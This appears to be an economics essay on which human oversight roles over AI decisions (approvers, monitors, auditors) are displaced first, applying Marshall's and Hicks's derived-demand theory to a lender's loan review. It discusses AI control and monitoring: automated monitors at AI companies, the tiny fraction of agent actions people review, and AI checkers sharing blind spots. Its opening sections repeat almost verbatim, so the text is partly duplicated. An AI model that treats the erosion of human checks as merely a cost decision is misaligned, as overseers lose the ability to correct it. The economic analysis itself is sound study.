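# Which human oversight roles AI will displace first, and what labor cost shares can predict

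## Oversight roles, cost shares and the two rival predictions

People are paid to approve, check or monitor many of the decisions that AI systems now make or prepare in lending, medicine, software and public administration. Since the late nineteenth century, economists have explained how much of any kind of work employers buy by its share of total cost, how easily something else can replace it, and how strongly buyers of the final product react to its price. It is an open question whether these three factors can predict which of the people overseeing AI will be displaced by it first.

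An oversight role is a job, or part of one, in which a person approves, checks, monitors or can overrule decisions that a machine or another worker makes or prepares. For example, a lender's AI system scores each personal loan application, and an employee compares the score with the applicant's documents and signs off before the money goes out. The employee supplies review, the service of checking a decision. The lender could instead get review from another source, such as a second model that compares the stated income with bank records and blocks applications where they don't match, so review can continue after the human reviewer has left.

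*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) follows a standard approach in labor economics, treating the making of any product as a set of tasks, including quality control, each done by people or machines. It defines automation as equipment, software or algorithms taking over a task that people used to perform. The task itself remains, so a lender that automates its sign-off may want as much checking as before, or more, but no longer want people to do it.

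### Who checks, and when

Sign-off is only one way a person can oversee a machine's decisions. The lender could use five, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does at the lender | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver of each decision | Looks at every scored application and signs it off | The loan does not go out |
| Second reader | Judges a file that a colleague or a model has also judged | The file waits, if the lender requires two readings |
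| Monitor who can intervene | Watches decisions as the system makes them and can stop one | The loan goes out |
| Handler of exceptions | Decides the applications that the system passes on as unusual | Those applications wait and all others go through |
| Auditor of samples | Reads a selection of past decisions and reports what is wrong | The loan has already gone out |

A person can hold one or more of these roles alongside other work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides a wrong output, and reports the pattern of errors to those who supervise the whole system. The radiologist's salary pays for both a medical task and at least one oversight role, which will matter when counting labor costs.

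Most public discussion uses the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these roles. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase has roots in several fields: aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person must authorize an attack; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest distinction, based on what the person's contribution does to the outcome. A person is *in* the loop if no decision can come out without them, and *on* the loop if decisions come out by default and the person can stop or change them. Baum and Laux argue that moving from one to the other changes the person's role in kind, whereas an older scale of automation treats it as a small difference in degree, a single step from "the computer acts if the human approves" to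 "the human has a limited time to veto". I think the table supports Baum and Laux, because if the person does nothing, a loan waits in the first case and goes out in the second.

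## Oversight roles, cost shares and the two rival predictions

AI systems now make or prepare decisions in lending, medicine, software and public administration, and people are paid to approve, check or monitor many of those decisions. Since the late nineteenth century, economists have explained how much of any kind of work employers buy by three factors: its share of total cost, how easily something else can do it, and how strongly buyers of the final product react to its price. It is still unclear whether economists can use these factors to predict which human overseers AI will displace first.

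An oversight role is a job, or part of one, in which a person approves, checks, monitors or can overrule decisions that a machine or another worker makes or prepares. For example, a lender's AI system scores each application for a personal loan, and an employee compares the score with the applicant's documents and signs off before the lender releases the money. The employee provides review, which is the service of checking a decision. The lender could also get review from another source, such as a second model that compares the stated income with bank records and blocks applications where the two don't match, so review can continue after the human reviewer has left.

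*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses a standard framework in labor economics, in which making any product requires a set of tasks, including quality control, and each task goes to people or to machines. Automation in this framework happens when equipment, software or algorithms take over a task that people used to perform. The task itself remains, so a lender that automates its sign-off may want as much checking as before, or more, but no longer want people to do it.

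### Who checks, and when

The lender could have a person oversee a machine's decisions in at least five ways, including signing off on them. These differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does at the lender | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver of each decision | Looks at every scored application and signs it off | The loan does not go out |
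| Second reader | Judges a file that a colleague or a model has also judged | The file waits, if the lender requires two readings |
| Monitor who can intervene | Watches decisions as the system makes them and can stop one | The loan goes out |
| Handler of exceptions | Decides the applications that the system passes on as unusual | Those applications wait and all others go through |
| Auditor of samples | Reads a selection of past decisions and reports what is wrong | The loan has already gone out |

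One person can hold several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides a wrong output, and reports the pattern of errors to others who supervise the system as a whole. The radiologist's salary then pays for both a medical task and oversight.

Most public discussion uses "human in the loop" for all of these roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person must authorize an action; and machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the terms by how the person affects the outcome. A person is *in* the loop if the system cannot issue a decision without them, and *on* the loop if it issues decisions by default but they can stop or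 change them. The lender's approver is in the loop and its monitor is on it. The auditor who reads logs afterwards is also on the loop in their scheme, as is the person who sets limits in advance and revises them later. *Over* the loop has no settled meaning. Singapore's data protection regulator, PDPC (2020), used "human-over-the-loop" for a supervisory role that Baum and Laux would probably call on the loop.

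Loose use of these words can mislead. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found technology executives using the phrase in 2025 for people who give a chatbot its instructions, people who take over at key moments, and people who check finished work. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that such talk makes a system sound safe while hiding what its human overseers do and achieve. A rule is harder to interpret loosely if it names a checkpoint, a point where work stops until a person has checked it. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents asks organizations to define the significant checkpoints at which a human must approve, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

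### What a check costs

The cost share of an input, written κ, is the spending on that input divided by the total cost of the product or decision. Suppose the lender's employee spends fifteen minutes checking each application and the employee's time costs $40 an hour, so each check costs $10. If everything else in the decision (finding the applicant, credit data, software, other staff) costs $190, the total is $200 and κ is 5%.

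The hourly figure is realistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case review in the main US food-assistance program, prices reviewers at $40 an hour, including benefits. It also assumes that the federal government reimburses a quarter of that, leaving the state to pay $30. An hour of checking therefore costs the agency that decides whether to keep it less than it costs the public as a whole, so a cost share depends on whose costs are counted.

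Published accounts seldom list the cost of human reviewers separately, but they do give upper limits. Independent mortgage lenders in the US spent an average of $12,209 to make a loan through their retail branches in 2025, according to MBA Newslink's *Chart of the Week*. Sales made up 60% of that. Processing, underwriting and closing together made up 20%, or about $2,440, and the underwriter who checks the file accounts for only part of that amount. Upstart, a US company whose AI models underwrite consumer loans for banks and credit unions, spent $34.5 million on borrower verification and servicing in the first quarter of 2025, about 16% of its $217.9 million in operating expenses, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025). That sum includes staff who service existing loans, and the systems they use, so the people who verify applications probably cost a good deal less. In both businesses, human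 review appears to be a small part of total costs.

### Removal and thinning

A lender can cut back on human checking by removing it or thinning it. Removal means that decisions a person used to check now take effect without human review, as when the lender lets its system approve every loan under $5,000 on its own. Thinning means that people still review decisions, but there are fewer reviewers, less time per case or a smaller fraction of cases checked. For example, an employee might still sign every file but have two minutes for it instead of fifteen.

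A person who goes from approving each decision to only being able to stop the system usually no longer has a role in most individual decisions, even if they keep their job and title. Some practitioners expect this to happen. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human".

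Headcount doesn't reliably show either change. Suppose the lender employs ten reviewers who check all of its 1,000 weekly applications. If applications grow to 10,000 a week and the same ten people still check 1,000, nobody has lost a job, but nine in ten applications go unchecked. Headcount could also fall without any loss of oversight, if better software let six people check every application as carefully as ten did before.

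The fraction of cases that a machine handles is also misleading, because the cases left to people tend to take longer. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 applications take five minutes each and 100 take thirty, so the week's checking takes 125 hours. If the machine takes over the 900 easy cases, it has automated 90% of cases but only 60% of the hours, and spot checks on the easy cases would add some hours back. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) generalizes this accounting, separating exceptions from mandatory signatures and sampled audits. It concludes that an AI agent's success rate is a poor measure of the percentage of human labor removed, and adds that moving hours to another department or job title does not remove them.

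The lowest figures for the fraction of work that people check come from AI companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from the companies' own disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading developers. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. But the fraction that people check can fall because the number of agents grows, even if no reviewers leave, so it isn't enough on its own to measure how much human checking has been lost.

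Counts of people, hours or cases also cannot show when thinning has reached its limit, because the lender's employee may sign every file and catch no errors. On Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory signature remains a gate however routine it becomes. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that, in practice, a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight.

### Two predictions from one number

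Borrowers want money, and the lender wants review because it wants loans that will be repaid. The lender's demand for review is a derived demand, Alfred Marshall's 1890 term for demand for an input that exists only because there is demand for what the input helps to produce. Demand for human reviewers is one step further removed, because the lender needs a person only as long as a person is the best available source of review, or a law or contract requires one. Reviewers can therefore lose work because people borrow less, or because a machine takes over the checking, even while lending booms.

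Cost shares have been used to make two predictions about which roles AI will displace first. One is that expensive roles will go first, because removing them saves the most. The other is that cheap roles are safe, because cutting them saves little. The two hardly conflict for a single loan, since both imply that a mortgage lender would consider replacing its salespeople, who account for 60% of the cost, well before its underwriters. They differ in what they count as "expensive" and "cheap".

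Cost shares can mislead partly because they don't reflect volume. The lender's $10 check is 5% of the cost of a decision whether the lender handles ten thousand applications a year or a million. Suppose a system that could do the check costs $3 million to build and almost nothing to run. At ten thousand applications, it saves $100,000 a year and takes thirty years to pay for itself. At a million, it pays for itself in under four months, so the reviewer is at risk only at the higher volume.

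Profit margins also make the claim that "nobody gains much" doubtful. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *IMBs Production Profits Remain Flat in First Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports production costs of $11,898 per loan and a pre-tax profit of $727. A check that took up 5% of that cost would come to about $595. Removing it would barely change the price of a mortgage but would raise the lender's profit by about four-fifths, at least until competitors did the same and the saving passed to customers.

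A role's cost share can also change. If AI cuts the other costs of the personal loan from $190 to $15 and the human check still costs $10, κ rises from 5% to 40%. A role that looked safe on the old figures is then the largest cost a manager could hope to cut. This matters more for AI than for most earlier machines, because the technology that might replace the reviewer also lowers the cost of the work under review.

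Spending on the reviewer can also understate what the checkpoint costs, because an approver on a modest salary may hold up a large amount of computing and delay a product. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They argue that the steps humans still perform become bottlenecks once the rest of a process runs at machine speed, and that competition then pushes companies to automate those steps too. The cost of these delays doesn't appear in κ, but a company that automates a role to avoid it is still following the logic of "expensive roles go first", with delay counted as part of the expense.

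That logic also overlooks roles that are expensive because few people can perform them and no machine yet can. Employers cannot automate these roles yet, however much they would save. They could drop the check without replacing it, but the errors that the reviewer would have caught would then reduce the saving or harm somebody else.

So cost shares can't settle which roles go first until we specify what has changed. The prediction that cheap roles are safe holds best when reviewers' pay rises and the technology stays the same. If pay for the lender's reviewers rises by a tenth, the cost of a loan rises by half a percent, few borrowers go elsewhere, and the lender has little reason to let anyone go. The prediction that expensive roles go first applies when a machine can take over the whole role at once. The arrival of AI is mostly a change of this second kind, which gives some reason to doubt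 that a small cost share protects a role.

### What to ask of each case

Testing the predictions requires the same facts about every oversight role, whether it belongs to a telephone exchange or a driverless taxi:

- The role's cost share, with a note of whose costs they are and whether the figure is a measurement or a ceiling.
- How easily something else can do the checking: whether a machine's detection rate, the fraction of errors it catches, comes near a person's, and at what price.
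- How demand for the final product responds to its price. A cheaper product may sell so much more that the employer needs more reviewers.
- Who bears the loss from an error. The private loss falls on the organization that uses the system and the external loss falls on others, such as a borrower whom the lender wrongly refuses.
- Whether a law, a regulator or a union protects the role. In US mortgage lending, as Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, reports, laws and regulators still look for a responsible person.
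- What happened, and when: removal, thinning or neither, with dates, so that a change in cost can be seen to come before or after the change in staffing.

Few cases supply all six, and the well-documented ones are not a random sample. An occupation that vanished, or that a union fought to keep, leaves statistics, hearings and newspaper stories, while a firm that quietly halves the time its staff spend on each file leaves almost no record. Historical cases therefore tend to overstate removal relative to thinning. They can show that a mechanism operated somewhere, and a clear counterexample can refute a universal prediction, but the share of cases that fit a prediction does not give the odds for the next role.

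## What the laws of derived demand say about human reviewers

The belief that a small cost share protects a worker goes back to an imaginary strike. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, supposed that plasterers stop work while nothing else about house-building changes. People want houses as much as before, and the bricklayers, carpenters and master builders work on the same terms. Builders finish fewer houses and sell each for a little more, and whatever remains of that price after they have paid for everything else is the most they can offer for plastering. Marshall gave four conditions under which that offer could climb a long way:

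- Builders have no good substitute for plasterers at a moderate price.
- House buyers would rather pay much more than go without.
- Plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, so even a 50% rise adds very little to the total and puts off few buyers.
- A slowdown in building sharply lowers what the other trades will work for, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

The lender's reviewers would be in a similar position if a law required a person to sign off on every loan. The textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* uses the same conditions to explain the high pay of US airline pilots. Pilots' salaries were small next to the cost of fuel and aircraft, airlines had few ways to replace pilots, and before deregulation in 1978 many airlines had no competitor on many of their routes. After deregulation, passengers could more easily choose a cheaper airline. Many airlines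 then got their pilots to accept pay cuts, so a small cost share was evidently not enough by itself to keep pay high.

Marshall also saw that builders could reduce their need for plasterers by leaving out the plaster, finding people outside the trade to do a tolerable job, or putting less plaster in each house. The lender can likewise drop a check, give it to software, or do less of it.

### Hicks's correction

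Marshall worked out the mathematics only for inputs that producers combine in fixed proportions, like the one blade and one handle in every knife. Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, let the proportions vary. If employers can buy any amount of the other inputs without driving up their prices, Hicks's formula for the elasticity of derived demand reduces to

λ = σ + κ(η − σ)

Here λ is the percentage fall in the use of an input when its own price rises by one percent. *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* (Hamermesh, 1984) presents the right-hand side rearranged as (1 − κ)σ + κη, where the two terms are separate effects of a rise in pay. The lender's reviewers can illustrate both.

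The term κη is the scale effect. If reviewers' pay rises by 1% and κ is 5%, a loan costs 0.05% more to make. Competing lenders pass that increase on to borrowers, who take out fewer loans. η determines how many fewer, and lenders need fewer checks as a result.

The term (1 − κ)σ is the substitution effect. Reviewers now cost 1% more, but the lender's inputs cost only 0.05% more on average, so reviewers have become 0.95% more expensive relative to that average. The lender therefore uses less of their time on each loan, and σ determines how much less. The formulas for both effects rely on competitive markets and constant returns to scale, under which a lender that doubled all its inputs would make twice as many loans.

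The formula needs another quantity when the supply of the other input is limited. Hicks calls it *e*, the percentage by which that supply grows when its price rises by one percent, and the full version is

λ = [σ(η + e) + κe(η − σ)] / [η + e − κ(η − σ)]

A limited supply of the other input lowers λ, because employers who switch to that input bid up its price, which makes switching less attractive. The reduction can be substantial for an input with a large share of cost. With σ = 3, η = 1 and κ = 50%, λ is 2.0 if the other input is in unlimited supply and 1.67 if *e* is 1. When κ is 2%, the same change lowers λ only from 2.96 to 2.92. A shortage of computing power would therefore do little to protect a small group of reviewers, because replacing them would use little of the supply.

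Hicks used the full formula to test Marshall's conditions one at a time. Better substitutes, more price-sensitive customers and a more elastic supply of other inputs always raise λ, as Marshall thought. A smaller cost share lowers λ only if η is greater than σ. If σ is greater, a smaller share *raises* λ. The reversal is easy to see with η = 1 and the other inputs in unlimited supply:

| How easily employers can replace the input | λ when κ = 2% | λ when κ = 50% |
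|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.2) | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Easily (σ = 3) | 2.96 | 2.0 |

In the top row, a 1% raise reduces work for the small input by about a third as much as for the large one. In the bottom row, it reduces work for the small input by about one and a half times as much as for the large one. Hicks's summary was that it is "important to be unimportant" only when consumers can substitute more easily than employers can.

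The middle column also shows that λ is almost equal to σ when the share is tiny, because no plausible raise would then change the price enough for the final customer to notice. For an oversight role that makes up 2% of cost, the effect of a raise on demand for reviewers therefore depends almost entirely on whether something else can do the checking.

### Why a small share can hurt

Economists accepted Hicks's algebra but struggled to explain it. Peirson's *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (1988) called the debate very confused and restated Hicks's condition. Hoffman's *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law* (2009) credits Martin Bronfenbrenner with showing in 1961 that Hicks's and D. H. Robertson's explanations were both wrong, although the various derivations led to the same rules. Hoffman had taught labor economics for nearly three decades and still had no explanation to give when graduate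 students asked for one.

The usual textbook explanation is George Stigler's, which *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand* (St John, 2025) retells. Carpenters' wages might be a sizable part of the cost of a house, while the wages of Irish carpenters are perhaps 3%. If only the Irish carpenters demanded a raise, builders would hire German or Italian carpenters instead. The Irish carpenters would lose their jobs despite their small share of the cost, which on Marshall's reasoning should make them safer than carpenters in general.

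Hoffman objects that this is a rather different situation from the one in the rule, and the objection seems right. Going from all carpenters to Irish carpenters both lowers κ and raises σ, while Hicks's correction applies even when σ stays the same. Hoffman compares two production functions with σ = 1, one where labor receives 80% of the cost and one where it receives 20%. If wages rise by 10% where labor's share is 80%, average cost rises by about 8%, so labor becomes only about 2% more expensive relative to the average. Where labor's share is 20%, the same raise makes it about 8% more expensive relative to the average. Employers have less reason to economize on an input with a large share of cost because a rise in its price also raises the average substantially.

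Another example in St John, taken from a labor economics textbook, uses an orchestra with 80 musicians and 5 ushers, all paid the same. If the ushers get a raise and two musicians replace two of them, demand for ushers falls by 40%. If the musicians get the raise instead and two ushers replace two of them, demand for musicians falls by only 2.5%. Reviewers, like the ushers, are usually the smaller group. A lender with 80 loan officers and 5 reviewers could replace 40% of its reviewers by moving two loan officers into review.

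Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, also found that Hicks was wrong to treat κ as a constant, because cost shares change with relative prices unless σ is exactly 1. Their corrected formula replaces κ with an expression for the changing share but is otherwise the same, and they conclude that Marshall's rule about substitutes no longer holds in general. The rule does still hold when the share is fixed. If an analyst measures the share at a particular lender and puts it into Hicks's formula, a higher σ still means a higher λ at that share. The correction matters more for forecasts, because today's share may be a poor guide to next year's.

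### A cheaper substitute instead of a higher wage

Marshall and Hicks asked what happens when an input's own price rises. AI leaves the reviewer's pay where it was and lowers the price of something else, which calls for a different formula. It takes three steps to derive, if the product uses one input with cost share κ and the price of the other input falls by 1%:

1. The other input accounts for 1 − κ of the cost, so the product becomes (1 − κ)% cheaper to make, and competition lowers its price by as much.
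2. Customers buy η(1 − κ)% more of it, and use of the first input rises in proportion.
3. The first input's price has not changed, so it is now (1 − κ)% dearer relative to the average, and producers use σ(1 − κ)% less of it in each unit of the product.

Together these effects change the use of the first input by (1 − κ)(σ − η) percent for each one percent change in the other input's price, which is Hamermesh's formula for the cross-price effect. If σ is greater than η, cheaper AI reduces the use of people. If η is greater, the extra sales outweigh the replacement and the employer needs more people.

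In this formula, a smaller cost share κ makes the effect stronger, whether it is positive or negative, because 1 − κ is closer to 1. With σ = 3 and η = 1, a 10% fall in the price of the substitute reduces use of the input by about 20% if the input's cost share is 2%, and by 10% if it is 50%. A small share therefore doesn't protect an input against a cheaper substitute. It protected the plasterers because the shock was a rise in their own pay.

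Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) applies the same two effects to AI and the whole labor market. Its main example of a strong scale effect is textiles, drawn from James Bessen's research. Power looms reduced the labor needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that total employment in the industry rose for decades, until people had about as much cloth as they wanted. The essay also reports that labor receives 67% of value added in the US industries that buy the most software relative to their output, against 55% in those that buy the least. These figures include all workers' pay, so they cannot show whether reviewers did as well as the workers whose output they check.

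For reviewers, the relevant η is usually the one for a whole industry. A single lender that cut its rates could win many customers from its rivals, so the demand it faces is very elastic. But if the price of AI falls for every lender at once, they all cut their rates, and new loans must come from people who would not otherwise have borrowed. *Labor Demand Elasticities* makes the same point with carpet buyers, who can switch manufacturers more easily than they can switch to tile. A forecast that uses one firm's η will overestimate how many reviewers' jobs the extra business saves.

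### Review and the people who supply it

AI can make execution cheaper, meaning the work that comes before the check, such as scoring an application or writing code. It can also make the check itself cheaper. A cheaper loan-scoring system and a cheaper document-checking system could have opposite effects on a lender's reviewers, so a single σ between "people" and "AI" is likely to be misleading.

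*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models the difference with two layers. People and AI are close substitutes in the lower layer, execution, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, while execution and evaluation are complements in the upper layer, with an elasticity below 1. Jobs that consist mostly of evaluation should then respond less to cheaper execution. According to the paper, a regression that ignores the layers may find an elasticity below 1 and so suggest that AI and human labor are complements, even though they compete directly in execution.

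AI does no evaluation in that model, which is why its evaluators are fairly safe. The lender, however, can buy an AI checker. Putting people and AI together inside review gives a different result, as an example with invented numbers shows. None of these are estimates:

- Review is 2% of the cost of a loan. More execution is a very poor replacement for it (σ = 0.1), and the elasticity of demand for loans is 1.
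- Inside review, people and AI checkers replace each other fairly easily (σ = 2).

Hicks's formula gives the elasticity of demand for review from any source as 0.1 + 0.02 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.118. If checks became 10% more expensive, the lender would buy only about 1.2% fewer of them, so review has the protection that Marshall described.

Now let the price of AI checks fall by 10% while reviewers' pay stays the same. For the people inside review, the "product" they help to make is review, so the η in the cross-price formula is 0.118. The result depends on how much of the review budget still goes to people:

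| People's share of review spending | Change in total review | Change in human review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1% | −1.9% |
| 30% | +0.8% | −13% |

In both cases the lender does slightly more checking but uses people for less of it. A small cost share protects review but not human reviewers, just as carpentry was secure in the story but the Irish carpenters were not. It even makes the reviewers less secure, because the lender hardly increases its checking when checking gets cheaper, so there is almost no extra work to replace what the AI checkers take. In this example people lose work if σ inside review is above 0.118, so even an AI that is a poor substitute for them can reduce their work.

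The table also suggests that the losses would speed up. When people receive 90% of review spending, AI checks are a small part of the total, so making them 10% cheaper has little effect. When people receive 30%, the same price cut causes a loss seven times as large.

Cheaper execution, by contrast, raises demand for review, because it makes loans cheaper and increases lending. With these numbers, a 10% fall in the price of everything except review raises that demand by about 8.8%. If the prices of execution and of AI checks both fall by 10%, human review grows by about 7% where people receive 90% of review spending, and shrinks by about 4% where they receive 30%. An employer early in this process could therefore truthfully report that AI had created work for its reviewers, but that would be weak evidence about what happens later.

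A shared budget can weaken even the favorable effect. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers and AI tokens, the units AI companies charge by, as complements in production, because more reviewers let a company safely ship more AI output. But both come out of one budget, and the AI bill is unpredictable. At the margin, money spent on tokens can't be spent on reviewers, so the two become substitutes.

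Economic Forces is more optimistic about supervision. In surgery, aviation or structural engineering, an error can cost far more than cheap production saves, so the essay expects production under human supervision to win there however cheap AI becomes. This is a persuasive reason to keep *review*. If an undetected error is ruinous, cheaper execution can't make up for a missing check, so σ between review and execution is close to zero. But the argument supports keeping the *person* only if people catch errors that AI checkers miss, or if the law requires a person to answer for the result. The essay mentions legal reasons, which may be the stronger part of its case.

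*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to accept the premise about errors. It argues that when one AI system verifies another, the two may have the same blind spots, in which case the verification produces false confidence. The AI check is then a worse service than the human one, and σ inside review is lower than a comparison of prices would suggest. But employers choose based on the evidence they have. If the errors that both systems miss stay hidden for years, the AI checker will look like a good substitute, and employers will replace people as if σ were high.

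### When execution becomes cheap

The 2% in the example would rise, just as the lender's 5% would become 40% if AI cut its other costs to $15. The change is larger for work that costs $20 to produce and $2 to check, where review starts at 9% of the total. If AI cuts the production cost to $0.20 and the cost of checking stays the same, the total falls from $22 to $2.20 and review becomes 91% of it.

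This calculation assumes one full check per item, whatever the prices. Chirinko and Mallick's point about changing shares applies here, because how far the share rises depends on σ between review and execution. At σ = 0.1, the employer cuts back a little on checks and the share reaches 86%. At σ = 1, the share stays at 9%, but only because the employer cuts review from $2 to about 3 cents per item. If the elasticity of product demand is also 1, sales grow about 66-fold while the total amount of checking stays the same, so reviewers lose no work even though almost every item goes out with next to no check.

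The value of σ that a model assumes therefore determines much of its result. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* starts from a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in which σ is always 1, and then adds a friction term that departs from it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the cost of execution is heading toward zero wherever people can measure the output, and that the human capacity to verify becomes the scarce resource that attracts the income. The jump from 9% to 91% supports the claim about execution, but the claim about verification also depends on people remaining the main source of it.

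As review's share of the cost rises, demand for it becomes more elastic. With σ = 0.1, η = 1 and no AI alternative, a 1% raise for all reviewers would reduce demand for their work by 0.18% when review is 9% of the cost and by 0.88% when it is 86%. The effect is larger at the higher share because the price customers pay would rise by nearly the same percentage as reviewers' wages.

If people receive 30% of review spending, the formula predicts that a 10% fall in the price of AI checks reduces human review by about 13% at review's old share of product cost, but by only about 8% at its new share of 86%. The drop is smaller because review is now most of what the product costs, so cheaper checks make the product much cheaper, customers buy more of it, and some of the additional checking goes to people. This smaller drop is hard to believe as a forecast, because a company with 86% of its costs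 in review has a strong reason to look for a way to replace all of it at once, and a formula for small price changes does not capture that decision.

### What elasticities leave out

Marshall warned about this limit in a footnote. He wrote that ordinary demand curves have no practical value except near the market's current position, and that the warning applies "with even greater force" to derived demand. The two-layer example shows how far off the small-change formula can be. Where people receive 90% of review spending, a 10% fall in the price of AI checks reduced human review by 1.9%. Multiplying by nine suggests that a 90% fall would reduce it by 17%. If σ inside review stays at 2 throughout, the reduction is about 70%, because people's share of spending shrinks as the price falls and each further cut has a larger effect on human review. An elasticity measured at the start would therefore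 have missed most of the loss, and tenfold price falls are ordinary for AI. λ also cannot describe an all-or-nothing choice about whether to keep a person at the checkpoint.

Laws and contracts add another difficulty because they can hold σ down for a time. *Labor Demand Elasticities* gives the example of New York State, where every public swimming pool must have a lifeguard. If lifeguards' wages rise, a city cannot replace the lifeguards, but over the years it can build fewer and larger pools. Similarly, a rule that requires a human signature on every loan sets σ near zero for the signature but does not regulate how many minutes the person spends on the file or how many loans one signature may cover.

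Economists have measured λ and σ many times, but for groups much broader than human reviewers. Hamermesh's survey put the long-run elasticity of demand for labor as a whole, at constant output, between 0.15 and 0.5. *Labor Demand Elasticities* reports an average of 0.45 across 32 studies of plants and narrowly defined industries, and St John puts σ between labor and capital at about 0.8. These figures cover workers of all kinds, mostly competing with machinery that could do only some of their work. Estimates for particular groups can be far from the average (St John cites some as high as 7 to 9 for teenagers), so using 0.8 for reviewers and AI checkers would be a guess.

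There is hardly any evidence on σ for oversight itself. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a related survey experiment in which respondents rated, on a scale, how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee and how important they considered human oversight of the AI's output. The experiment varied the complexity of the tasks, not the price of the AI. These attitudes may influence σ, but nobody can calculate σ from them. Calculating it would require records of what an organization paid for human checks and for AI checks with a similar detection rate, and of how many of each it bought before and after the prices changed.

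## When an organization gains by removing a reviewer

To decide whether to keep a person at a checkpoint, an employer can compare the total cost of the work with and without the reviewer and choose the lower. This comparison doesn't require knowing an elasticity.

Economists' task models describe this choice. In the version Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a narrow task, such as welding a car part, so employers use whichever costs less per unit of work. The lender's human check costs $10, so an equally good automated check would replace every reviewer at $9.90 but none at $10.10.

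The $9.90 check would save the lender 10 cents on a $200 loan decision, or 0.05%. Restrepo calls technologies with such small savings "so-so". They displace as many people as better ones would, but they make the product only slightly cheaper, so they bring in hardly any new business that would create other work.

Restrepo adds a reason why measured elasticities do little to predict such a switch. They describe how employers respond to prices, whereas automation changes which tasks a machine can do. Firms that automate therefore end up with a smaller labor share even if σ between labor and capital is below 1.

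### Evidence that labor costs drive automation

If employers follow this rule, they should buy more machines when labor costs more. Minimum wages provide a good test because governments set them, not the firms that buy the machines. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) links robot imports to US Census records of manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2021 and compares similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the mean. For example, if the mean adoption rate were 1%, it would rise to about 1.08%.

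Fortune (2026) reports similar findings from Turkey and Germany. In Turkey, a 33.5% rise in the minimum wage in 2016 led medium and large firms to use more robots. In Germany, plants with many manual workers in routine jobs were the most likely to respond to the 2015 minimum wage. The US paper does not measure what happened to employment afterwards (Fortune, 2026).

Freeman (2020) reports on Chinese firms that imported robots between 2001 and 2012. Minimum wages again raised adoption, with larger effects in large firms, in routine work and in labor-intensive industries. The result for labor-intensive industries gives some support to the prediction that expensive roles are displaced first. One robot replaced about 15 workers on average, yet firms that used robots employed more people. Restrepo cautions that growth at these firms is weak evidence about workers overall, since the firms expand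 relative to their competitors.

Aging workforces offer a second test. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, note that workers up to age 55 do most manual production work, so a shortage of them raises its cost. They compared countries' robot numbers from 1993 to 2014 with the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to younger ones. A 10-point rise in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Aging alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries.

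Automation might have changed the age mix, for instance by discouraging young immigrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted aging from past birthrates and found a very similar pattern. They also found that aging had no effect on computers or manual machine tools, which don't replace production workers in the same way. Automation's response to aging was strongest in industries that relied on younger workers and in which machines could do more of the work.

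None of these studies covers reviewers, and all of them examine changes in the cost of labor rather than the cost of machines. They are good evidence that employers compare the two costs, but their effect sizes can't be applied to human oversight.

### What one check is worth

In a task model, the product requires every task, so a person or a machine must always do it. Review is different because the lender can leave out a check and still make the loan. The employer therefore has to ask what a check is worth as well as who can do it most cheaply. The loss that a check prevents, on average, is

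value of a check = error rate × detection rate × loss per error

Suppose an AI system makes errors in 1% of its decisions, a person who checks them catches 30% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs the organization $500. The check prevents 0.01 × 0.30 × $500 = $1.50 of loss per decision. If the check costs $2, the organization gains 50 cents per decision by dropping it, even if no machine can do the checking. If each error costs $5,000 instead, the same check prevents $15 of loss per decision and is worth keeping.

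If a better AI system then makes errors in only 0.1% of decisions, the check again prevents $1.50 in losses, and the organization again gains by dropping it. The reviewer's skill and cost haven't changed, but the reviewer loses the job because the AI makes fewer errors.

This calculation doesn't use the check's share of total cost. The result is the same whether a $2 check makes up 1% of the cost of a $200 decision or 80% of the cost of a $2.50 one.

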